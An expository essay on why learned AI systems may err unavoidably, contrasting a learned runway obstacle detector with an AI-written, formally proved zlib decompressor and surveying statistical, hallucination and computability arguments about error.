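# Unavoidable error in learned AI systems and their use in critical software

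## Algorithms, heuristics and learned functions

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from examples. In supervised learning, the most familiar kind, people collect inputs and label each one with the correct output, such as a photograph with the label "pedestrian". A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until its outputs closely match the labels, and the finished function can be used on unlabelled inputs. This process produces neural networks that recognise images and, with some differences, language models, which generate text and program code by predicting how a passage continues. Aviation engineers want to use learned functions for tasks that conventional methods can't handle, such as perception in poor visibility. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe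 these functions as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements".

A function learned from examples can agree with all of them and still be wrong on other inputs. This is a long-standing worry, and some computer scientists conclude that learned systems will always make some errors and have no place in critical software, meaning software whose failure can kill, injure or cause very large loss. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists flight control, emergency reactor shutdown and radiation therapy among the systems where such failures matter. It also warns that no system is free of risk, and that a safe one keeps its risk below a level that society tolerates. An error in one part is therefore not enough to determine whether the whole system is safe.

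### Making change with odd coins

Suppose a shop uses coins worth 1, 3 and 4, and a machine must pay out any amount in as few coins as possible. That requirement is a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are correct for each input. For the amount 6, it permits only 3+3. For 9, it permits either 3+3+3 or 4+4+1. An error is any output that the specification does not permit. If nobody has written a specification, an output that defeats the intended purpose counts as an error.

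An algorithm, in the strict sense, is a method that comes with an argument that it meets its specification on every input. (Computer scientists often use the word more loosely, for any step-by-step procedure.) One algorithm for the coins works upward from 1. For each amount, it looks up the best piles already found for the amounts smaller by 1, 3 and 4, takes the smallest of those piles and adds the missing coin. This always produces a best pile because any best pile contains a coin worth 1, 3 or 4, and removing that coin must leave a best pile for the remainder. Otherwise, a smaller pile for the remainder would give a smaller pile for the whole.

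A heuristic is a method that often gives a good answer but comes with no argument that it always does. One example is making change by repeatedly paying out the largest coin that fits. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, this rule uses the fewest coins for every amount up to 5, but it pays 6 as 4+1+1 when 3+3 would use one coin fewer. With American coins worth 1, 5, 10 and 25, the rule always uses the fewest coins. A proof of that fact makes the rule an algorithm for American change, even though its steps are the same.

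How often does the heuristic fail on the odd coins? It pays one coin too many on 6, 10, 14 and every fourth amount after that. If all amounts from 1 to 100 are equally likely, its error rate is 24%. If no customer is ever owed more than 5, the error rate is zero. An error rate is the probability of an error on an input drawn from a stated distribution, so it describes a method and a distribution together. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write it for a neural network N as

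error rate = Σₓ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · p(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x. Here f(x) is the right answer for x, p(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and the bracketed term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Engineers call p the operational profile. The formula assumes that each input has a single right answer. If a specification permits several, the bracketed term should be 1 when the output is not one of them and 0 when it is.

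A training procedure given five examples, the amounts 1 to 5 with their best piles, produces a learned function, in this case one from amounts to piles. The largest-coin rule and the true algorithm both agree with all five examples, as do infinitely many other functions that differ from one another from 6 upward. Which function the procedure produces therefore depends on the procedure's design and the form of the function.

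### Randomness is a separate matter

Learned systems can make errors without any randomness, though people often attribute these errors to the systems' "probabilistic" nature. The coin heuristic involves no chance and always pays 6 as 4+1+1. An ordinary trained image network also gives the same answer, right or wrong, whenever it receives the same image. Chance affects only which image it receives. Language models do usually choose each piece of text by a weighted random draw. If a user turns the draw off and always takes the most probable piece, the model gives the same answer each time, even when that answer is wrong.

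A randomised algorithm can be exactly correct. Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, can choose one item at random, move the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then sort each part the same way. These choices affect how long it takes, but the list always ends up sorted.

Some randomised algorithms can return a wrong answer, but even these differ from learned functions. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers runs random trials, each proven to mistake any given composite number for a prime with probability at most one in four. Twenty independent trials reduce that probability to below one in a trillion. The bound holds for every composite number because the only randomness is in the program's own choices. A learned function's error rate is an average over the inputs it receives in use, so it can change when those inputs change.

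### A runway detector and a file decompressor

Boeing and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have studied an automated taxi system that guides an aircraft around an airfield, for instance from the gate to the runway. According to Boeing, a learned perception subsystem detects and classifies the objects and markings in view. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has demonstrated experimental taxi and runway safety systems of this kind under the EASA project, using a Cessna Caravan as the test aircraft. The core of such a system is a network that receives a camera image of a runway and reports either an obstacle or a clear path.

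Nobody can write a full specification for the obstacle detector. "Report an obstacle when there is one" states its purpose, but nobody can list which arrays of pixel values show a deer at dusk. The labelled images are used in place of a written specification, and Bensalem and colleagues cite the slogan "data is the new specification" for this practice. The detector can miss an obstacle, which may cause a collision, or report one that is not there, which stops an aircraft needlessly. It is a learned component, meaning a learned function that runs inside the deployed system, and the aircraft acts on its outputs before anyone can review them.

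A file decompressor, by contrast, has a central requirement that can be stated in one line: compressing any data and then decompressing the result must give back the original. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, a programming language that also supports writing machine-checkable proofs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean*, the slides of a talk in March, that the AI had no special training for theorem proving. The AI's version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved the code correct. De Moura (2026) reproduces the theorem in *Lean*, the slides of a second talk in May. It covers all data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) at every compression level.

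An AI-written program for opening compressed files is ordinary code that people can read, test and prove correct, and it runs without a neural network. The model may have written a hundred wrong drafts first, but they harm nobody as long as a reliable check rejects them before they reach the user. This arrangement matters more as models write more of the world's software. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), de Moura put the AI-written share of new code at Google and Microsoft at 25–30% and complained that nobody was formally verifying the output.

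In the runway detector, the learned function's errors appear in answers it computes while the aircraft is moving, whereas in the decompressor they appear in a single object, produced once, that people can examine for as long as they like. This difference does not depend on the kind of model. A language model that writes commands and immediately runs them unchecked is like the runway detector in this respect.

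### Where the claim comes from

Alan Turing made the best-known remark on the subject in a February 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, a machine then being designed at Britain's National Physical Laboratory: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (*The Essential Turing*, 2004). In context, the remark is a plea for leniency towards machines. Turing was answering an objection based on a result in logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. The objection was that a human mathematician would search for new methods and eventually decide. Turing replied that the machine could be allowed to give an occasional wrong answer instead of none, and that mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques. He added that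 the theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine can show if it is not expected to be infallible.

The mathematics behind the remark therefore concerns a task that has no algorithm, whereas making change and decompressing a file both have one. Where an algorithm was available, Turing was strict about errors. Earlier in the lecture he said that error bounds must rest on proved inequalities, because a digital computer lacks the common sense that a human calculator uses to spot a bad result. He said that statistical estimates from repeated runs with random rounding "leave much in doubt".

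The case against heuristics in critical software comes mostly from David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In one of the essays he submitted with his resignation, Parnas distinguished two meanings of "artificial intelligence" (*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, 1985). "AI-1" is the use of computers on problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. "AI-2" is a technique in which programmers ask experts for their rules of thumb, encode them, and add another rule whenever a case turns up that the old ones miss. Parnas found the resulting programs poorly understood and hard to predict, and wrote that "one never knows when the program will fail."

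He was therefore criticising rules that people wrote by hand, and he explicitly placed a speech recogniser built on Bayesian statistics outside AI-2. In other essays in the set, he argued that conventional programming methods could not produce trustworthy software for missile defence either, and that proofs at the time covered only small programs and might rest on a wrong specification.

Parnas (1988) continued to attack "cut and try" methods, and in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) he explicitly included learned systems. He recalled an early doctoral thesis that defined a heuristic program as one that "does not always get the right answer", and stated that machine-learning algorithms are heuristic and may fail in unusual situations. In support, he argued briefly that learning programs can settle on a solution that is not the best and that their experience may be incomplete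 or biased. In a later reply to a reader's letter, in *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, he wrote that nobody will be able to trust a program that owes its design to AI methods and lacks a basis in "solid mathematical models".

The 2017 column also names two situations in which heuristics are safe, and they matter a good deal for AI-written code. A program may use a heuristic to choose among several solutions that the specification already accepts. It may also use one to speed up a search that will either find a solution or establish that none exists. A language model that proposes programs to a proof checker comes close to these exceptions, since many different programs meet the decompressor's specification and the checker turns away drafts whose proofs fail. (Such a search can still end with nothing, which Parnas's second condition does not allow.)

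Parnas's advice is harder to follow for the runway detector. He preferred verifiable algorithms to heuristics and, failing that, thought it wiser to change the problem. An airport could fit every vehicle with a transmitter, but this would not help detect deer. According to Bensalem and colleagues, one reason to use machine learning is that nobody can program the required function directly. If they are right, the choice is between a learned detector, some other sensor, and a human observer, all of which make mistakes.

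Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, applies the argument to language models that write code. He writes that the statistical AI behind them "computes not the right solution but the most likely solution." In his view, even a very good system of this kind gives only a probably correct answer, and the uncertainty compounds when a program has many parts. He argues that people should still use models to propose both code and specifications, but that proof tools should check one against the other, which moves software "from probable to provable". The zlib conversion a few months later followed much the same pattern. The model's output was only probably right until the proof check established that it was correct.

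Meyer holds that how correct a program needs to be depends on how serious its failures would be. He calls software Acute when a malfunction may cause a catastrophe. Business software is the large body of enterprise programs, which have to work even though their failures are less serious. Casual software, such as a website script or a plan for a dance club, can misbehave often and still be acceptable. The owner of a shaky demo, for example, avoids the inputs that crash it. Meyer applies his nearly all-or-nothing standard of correctness to the Acute and Business classes.

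Meyer is far more relaxed about image analysis, where he counts a tool that errs less often than the best human experts as a gain. The runway detector falls between these two judgements. It does image analysis, so "less often wrong" is a sensible goal by his account, but it is also part of an Acute system. His remedy does not apply to the detector, because it requires a written specification to check against and the detector has none.

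### Three readings of the claim

People who say that learned systems cannot be free of error may mean different things. The strongest version of the claim is that every learned system errs somewhere. Bensalem and colleagues come close to it when they write that failures are too easy to find and that a perfect learned model for a real-world application does not seem likely. So does Meyer, who suggests that hallucinations, the confident falsehoods of language models, are essential to the technology. These are judgements from experience, made without proof. The claim is false if it covers every task, because a function learned for the coin amounts from 1 to 100 can be right on all of them, and anyone can check the hundred answers. Its defenders therefore have to say which tasks they mean, and a single learned function proved correct on such a task would refute them.

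A more careful reading is that testing can never show a learned system to be free of error. This is a claim about evidence, so it could be true even of a system that never errs. The hundred coin amounts are again an exception, because all of them can be tested, and Parnas pointed out in 1985 that early digital devices had few enough states for engineers to test them exhaustively. But there are about 10^24,082 possible grey-scale images of only 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, and a decompressor also has far too many possible inputs to test. On this reading, nearly all sizeable software has the same limitation, but for ordinary code, unlike learned systems, proof offers another way to show that it is free of error.

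The most modest reading is that training by itself does not guarantee correctness. The five coin examples already show this for ordinary fitting, since a rule that matched all five failed on the next amount. Parnas's complaint about never knowing when a program will fail also supports this reading better than the others. Under this reading, a learned function could still be right everywhere, and someone could prove it afterwards. The builder of the decompressor can easily accept this, because the guarantee there comes from the proof, but the builder of the runway detector has to find a guarantee somewhere else.

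## Why training on data leaves some error

According to several statistical arguments, a function learned from examples will still have some error. Each argument depends on assumptions about the task, which fit the runway detector much better than the decompressor.

### Identical readings from different runways

Suppose a sensor on a taxiing aircraft often returns a certain reading, and the runway has an obstacle on 3% of those occasions and is clear on the rest. A function of the reading alone cannot distinguish the two cases. If it always reports a clear runway for this reading, it is wrong 3% of the time, and if it always reports an obstacle, it is wrong 97% of the time. Choosing between the two reports at random does not help, because reporting an obstacle with probability r gives an error rate of 0.03 + 0.94r, which is lowest when r is zero. More training data would give a more accurate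 estimate of the 3% but would not lower it.

Statisticians call the error that remains for every possible function of the given inputs the irreducible error, or Bayes error. For a yes-or-no question it is

irreducible error = Σₓ p(x) · min(η(x), 1 − η(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of input x, and η(x) is the probability of an obstacle given x. If the ambiguous reading makes up 2% of all readings and every other reading shows for certain whether there is an obstacle, the irreducible error of the whole task is 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.06%.

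The argument depends on overlap, meaning that two situations with different right answers can produce the same input. The data need not contain exact repeats. Two photographs of a runway almost never match pixel for pixel, but a runway with a deer hidden behind a rise can produce the same image as one with no deer. The error is irreducible only for the given inputs, so a second camera at another angle could remove it. The size of the error is hard to measure because nobody knows η for real images. If people label the training images from the images alone, they will label the runway clear even when a deer is hidden, and the data will not show the overlap.

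The function with the lowest error rate may be the wrong one to install. In the example, it always reports a clear runway for that reading, so it misses every obstacle that produces it. If a collision is more than about 32 times as bad as a needless stop (97 divided by 3), it is better to report an obstacle, even though the report will be wrong 97% of the time.

If two originals compressed to the same file, no program could return both, and the round-trip theorem that the AI proved in Lean would be false. Each compressed file therefore has only one original, at least within the theorem's size limit, so the decompressor has no overlap and its irreducible error is zero.

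A vague request can reintroduce overlap. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and receives an answer about mobile phones. A request for "a decompressor" is similarly ambiguous because there are many compression formats, but a precise specification removes the ambiguity.

### Filling in a table

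Even without overlap, a finite set of examples does not determine the right answers for other inputs. Suppose the detector receives only three yes-or-no signals: a radar echo, a warm spot and movement. These can occur in eight combinations, and the training data give the right report for six of them. The right reports for the other two could be any of four pairs. For each pair, the table shows how many of the two reports each learning procedure gets right.

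| Right answers for the two unseen combinations | Procedure that answers "clear, clear" | Procedure that answers "obstacle, clear" |
|---|---|---|
| clear, clear | 2 | 1 |
| clear, obstacle | 1 | 0 |
| obstacle, clear | 1 | 2 |
| obstacle, obstacle | 0 | 1 |

Both procedures get four of the eight answers right, and so would any other. Schaffer in 1994 and Wolpert in 1996 proved general versions of this result, known as no-free-lunch theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that, averaged over all yes-or-no problems, every learning procedure is exactly 50% accurate on unseen inputs. So for every procedure there is some problem on which it gets at least half of the unseen inputs wrong.

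The average weights every possible labelling of the inputs equally, and almost all of those labellings have no pattern. A thousand unseen inputs have 2^1000 possible labellings. Fewer than 2^901 programs are 900 bits long or shorter, so fewer than one labelling in 2^99 has a description even 10% shorter than a plain list of its labels. The correct labels for runway images do have patterns. For example, moving a deer one pixel to the left in an image doesn't change its label.

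Lattimore and Hutter (2011) built on this objection in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. They gave a classification method that favours simple labellings and showed that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, it performs well on all problems whose labellings are compressible. The method can still make errors, so their result is a response to the 50% figure but does not guarantee a perfect detector.

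Every learning procedure that relies on data alone must have an inductive bias, a preference among functions that fit the examples equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, accept this but reject the sceptical conclusion that all procedures are equally unjustified. A standard procedure takes a model, meaning a set of candidate functions, as an extra input, and its justification comes from guarantees that hold relative to that model. Comparing procedures on held-out examples also involves a bias. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) treats that comparison as another learning procedure, which does well only if the real problems happen to suit it.

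In the coin example from the previous section, the best piles for the amounts 1 to 5 did not determine the function, but adding an outside assumption can determine it. Suppose the procedure considers only functions of the form "fewest coins worth 1, a and b". The example for 3 is a single coin worth 3 and the example for 4 is a single coin worth 4, so the only remaining candidate uses coins worth 1, 3 and 4, and it is right for every amount. The shop's specification justifies the assumption, but nobody has a comparable statement about images of deer.

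### How many examples are enough

Learning theory turns assumptions of this kind into sample sizes. Suppose that the right function belongs to a finite class H, and that the examples are independent draws from the distribution that the system will meet in use. Suppose also that the procedure returns some function in H that agrees with all m examples. A function whose error rate is above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| such functions, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

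m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

With that many examples, the procedure returns a function with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Computer scientists call such a function "probably approximately correct". If H holds every rule that fits into 1,000 bits, an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 70,000 examples. An error rate of one in a million takes about 700 million. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, the formula gives more than a billion examples for an error rate of 1%. Networks of that size often reach that rate with far fewer, so the formula's number is sufficient but can be much larger than necessary.

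For infinite classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces ln |H|. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to this dimension divided by ε.

The required number of training examples grows without limit as ε approaches zero, and better mathematics cannot avoid this in general. If a scene makes up one in a million of the images a detector will receive, there is about a 37% chance that a million independent training images will not include it. Two candidate functions that differ only on that scene then fit the data equally well, and whichever one the training procedure returns would be wrong if the other were correct. Ten million images reduce the probability to about one in 22,000, but other scenes may be rarer still.

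A finite sample can sometimes be enough to learn a function exactly. If any two functions in the class disagree on at least 1% of inputs, a function with an error rate below 1% must be exactly right. The coin example works for a similar reason. But the remaining δ, the chance of an unlucky sample, disappears only if somebody chooses the examples deliberately or checks the result afterwards.

All of this also assumes that the class contains the right function. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it and dominated language modelling in the 1980s and 1990s. The prompt "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same prompt with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both cases, so if the two prompts are equally common, it must err at least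 half the time. This is the same problem as the runway overlap, but a model that uses the whole sentence can avoid it.

A letter-counting example shows that a better model can sometimes remove an error that looked permanent. In ten trials, the language model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Such models receive text in chunks, for instance D/EEP/SEE/K, which hide individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled out the word and counted reliably.

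### When use differs from training

The sample-size bound covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the examples. Suppose fog appears in one training image in a thousand, and the detector misjudges all the foggy images and no others, so its error rate is 0.1%. At an airport where a fifth of the images are foggy, the same detector has an error rate of 20%.

If no input is more than B times as probable in use as it was in training, the error rate in use is at most B times the error rate on the training distribution. In the fog example, B is 200, and the error rate grows by the full factor of 200. If a kind of input never occurred in training, there is no finite B, and the error rate on the training distribution sets no limit on the error rate for such inputs. Kalai and colleagues suspect that something similar can happen with the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or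 a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training text.

As long as the right answers stay the same, a change of distribution can only expose errors that the function already had. A function that is right on every input has an error rate of zero under any distribution. The decompressor's theorem will therefore hold whatever files people compress in ten years, but the builder of the detector has to forecast what the detector will encounter, including weather and animals.

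### Facts that appear only once

Language models generate statements, so their errors need a somewhat different treatment. Pretraining, the first stage of their training, fits a probability distribution to a large body of text and produces a base model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calculates how often such a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. In the paper's simplified setting, each document states at most one fact, the documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, such as who ate a tuna sandwich, where and why, so no rule could determine them.

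The probability that the next document will state a fact missing from the training text is close to the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once, an estimate that Kalai and colleagues trace to Turing. The estimate works because a document removed at random from the training set can stand in for the next one, and the remaining documents lack its fact exactly when that fact appeared once.

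The second ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast is 30%. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements that it generates with a given probability also have that probability, on average, in real text. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much probability as real text does. But among arbitrary statements nothing distinguishes the unseen truths from the far more numerous falsehoods, so nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods. With probability at least 99% over the choice of training set, their simplest bound is

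hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · |facts| / |possible falsehoods| − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually tiny. If half of all posts about lunches occur once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports.

Kalai and Vempala warn that this does not make hallucination inevitable, and they find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate on facts that follow from rules, such as 572 < 120523. The bound also does not explain why language models were notorious for inventing book and article titles, since a published title usually appears in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

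*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship with small models that predict each item from the one before. The models were trained on 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and the experiment varied how often records repeated. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The first term of the bound alone would give twice that final rate, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

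They then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This reduced hallucination by up to 40%, and in fine-tuned language models the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. The assumption that a model is calibrated therefore matters in practice, and a builder can give up some calibration to reduce hallucination.

### From generating to judging

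*Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives a broader bound by comparing two tasks. One is to generate valid statements. The other is to judge whether a given statement is valid, on a test in which half of the statements come from real text and half are random errors. Any base model can serve as a judge: it accepts a statement if its own probability of generating that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem is

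generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the accepted statements' total probability under the model and their total probability in real text.

The proof covers two kinds of misjudgement. When the judge accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|, but its weight in the test is only 1/(2|E|), so the statement adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the judging error. When the judge rejects valid statements, a nearly calibrated model must give all rejected statements about the same total probability as the valid ones among them have in real text. There are at most |V| rejected valid statements, each with probability at most 1/|E| under the model, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of that total and the rest goes to errors.

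Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining should keep δ small. If a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve the fit to the training text, so an optimised model has little of this imbalance left.

Because the theorem applies to judging in general, it covers poor models and misleading inputs as well as arbitrary facts. It also allows prompts and counts "I don't know" as a valid answer. Birthdays make a convenient example. Take 100 million training examples, each a question about somebody's birthday with its answer, and let 20 million of them concern people who appear only once. There are 364 wrong dates for each person. The version of the theorem for arbitrary facts then gives, with probability at least 99%,

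error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ ≈ 0.180 − δ

where N is the number of examples. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore give a wrong date at least 18.0% of the time. The same theorem supplies a calibrated method that errs at most 20.1% of the time, so the bound is nearly tight. With one million examples and the same 20% share, the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7%, because the term for sampling error is larger. If every birthday appears several times, the bound guarantees no errors at all. It also guarantees none if δ reaches 0.18.

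### Are all unseen statements alike?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model cannot avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. They call the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data its innovation rate. Suppose that at most K statements are true, and that all |U| unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the data. Each unseen statement is then true with probability at most K/|U|. If that ratio is one in a million, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the model's innovation rate goes to false statements. This result does not depend on calibration or the size of the training set, so more data alone cannot prevent hallucination in a model that keeps producing new statements.

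The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In this framework, a statement counts as a fact if and only if the source of the training text could have produced it. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that, under the original assumptions, a model has almost no chance of discovering anything. Yet while they were working on the paper, AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra.

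They replace the assumption with a frontier of candidate statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that draws from the frontier can expect one discovery per falsehood. At 90%, it can expect nine. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. Training sets with more facts that appear only once consistently led to more discoveries. So the number of these facts sets a minimum for hallucination and also limits how much a model can discover, while the number of discoveries per falsehood depends on how much structure the field has.

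A similar division appears in work that starts from other definitions. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that learning to generate without hallucination is impossible from truthful examples alone, even with only two hypotheses to choose between. It becomes possible if the learner can assume that the facts belong to a class of finite VC dimension.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied what happens as the data grow without limit. In their model, a generator sees more and more strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones. They proved that for any countable collection of possible languages, some generator makes only finitely many errors, though the theorem does not limit when the last error occurs. The languages that a computer program can recognise form such a collection, so permanent error on them is avoidable in principle. This is compatible with the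 bound for calibrated models, because a generator here may keep to a small part of the language, whereas a calibrated model has to spread its probability as real text does. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that some uncountable collections are harder. For any chosen error rate, there are collections on which no generator can go below that rate, and on one collection no generator can be sure of producing even a single correct string.

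Limited memory can cause errors even when the training data contain every fact. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies a system that has to recognise a set of random facts among a far larger number of plausible falsehoods. To accept every fact and wrongly accept only a fraction ε of the falsehoods, the system must store about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. That is 6.6 bits for an error rate of 1% and 20 bits for one in a million. When memory is limited, the most efficient way to estimate the probability that a statement is true is to give high confidence to all the facts and some of the falsehoods. This may help to explain the invented book titles. One possible remedy is to have the model look facts up in an external database, so that it doesn't have to store them in its weights.

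### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that can abstain, which means declining to answer instead of risking an error. The system combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. The database returns only facts that its builders stored, while the calculator constantly produces new statements, such as sums that nobody has written down, which are true because arithmetic follows rules. Meyer, who suspects that hallucinations are essential to language models, could fairly reply that nobody had to train this system. Still, the example shows that the bounds apply to models fitted closely to text and not to every system that answers questions.

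Abstaining reduces the number of inputs a system answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can avoid all hallucination by abstaining on every input, so the difficulty is to avoid errors while guaranteeing answers on a large set of inputs. (The note then uses computability theory, which the next section covers.) To abstain selectively, a system also needs some sign of which answers are doubtful.

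In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested a simple sign of this kind on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The approximate shares below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right / wrong / declined, one answer | Right / wrong / declined, with the comparison |
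|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

Wrong answers fell sharply for all four models, but so did right ones. Some errors remained, since a model can give the same wrong answer twice. A developer who ranks models by accuracy alone would reject the change. Most well-known benchmarks rank models this way. Of ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and a right one earns one point, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above t. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the comparison, so they would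 have scored higher by declining every question.

On the runway, a detector that abstains on the ambiguous reading avoids the whole irreducible error of 0.06%, but it gives no answer for 2% of its inputs. The aircraft is still moving, so a person or another system has to decide whether it should stop. Abstaining does much less harm when a language model is writing a decompressor, because the user has no program for the time being but no file is damaged.

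### Programs that a checker can judge

The assumption that unseen statements are all alike is especially weak for programs. A program's text and the rules of its programming language determine whether it meets a precise specification, even if nothing like it appeared in the training data. A model can still write wrong programs, because its training was finite and the next specification may be unlike any in its training data. But telling a wrong program from a right one doesn't require collecting more data, and Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

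*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) bounds the probability of error for systems that plan a robot's movements. A planner proposes up to q candidates in turn, and a checker accepts or rejects each one. If the checker accepts any given invalid candidate with probability at most ε, the system outputs an invalid plan with probability at most q · ε. With 1,000 candidates and an ε of one in a million, that is 0.1%. The bound does not depend on how bad the planner is, but a poor planner will more often end up with no accepted plan, which amounts to abstaining.

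The checker's error bound ε must hold for every invalid candidate, whatever the planner proposed before. A fixed set of tests does not meet this condition, because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time, so its probability of acceptance is one. A sound verifier never approves a program that breaks its specification, so its ε is zero and the number of wrong drafts makes no difference. The runway detector has no such verifier, because a device that could tell whether each report was right would already be able to detect what is on the runway.

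## What computability theory and hostile inputs add

The statistical bounds in the previous section depend on the training data, and several of them drop to zero when the right answers follow from rules. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, to give a proof that works for any training data. They conclude that every language model will produce false answers, whatever its architecture, training method or prompt.

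### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a program that takes any string of text, always stops, and returns another string. They assume that a function f gives the one correct answer to each question. Training produces a series of versions of the program, one after each example. By their definition, the model hallucinates if every version answers at least one question wrongly.

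The argument begins with a numbered list of models, with a separate entry for each stage of training. The list may be endless, but a program must be able to print it. All existing language models fit on such a list because their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. All possible questions are numbered too. The correct answer to question 1 is then defined as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on.

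| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong about the question with the same number. Mathematicians call the method diagonalisation, because the correct answers differ from those on the diagonal of the table. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of the model with the same number and all earlier models. The correct answer to question 10, for example, differs from the answers of models 1 to 10. Model 10 is then wrong about question 10 and every question after it.

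The proof is valid, but it defines the truth only after fixing the list of models. The function f is computable, since a program can answer question 7 by running model 7 and changing the output. That program is always right about f, which is possible only because it is not on the list. No program can print a complete list of the programs that always stop, so for models in general the theorem shows only that for each model there is some truth it gets wrong. It does not show that models must get any particular truth wrong. For example, the decompressor's specification defined the right answers before anyone trained a model, and a correct program for it exists.

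The theorem also applies only when there are infinitely many possible questions. A camera can produce only finitely many images, so a learner that memorised its examples would be right about every image once it had seen them all. Nobody could collect that many images, but that is a limit on the amount of data, which the statistical arguments already cover.

Xu and colleagues also name specific tasks on which models must fail, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100 there are about 10^30 strings, far too many for any program to write, so the example shows a limit on computing time rather than one specific to learning.

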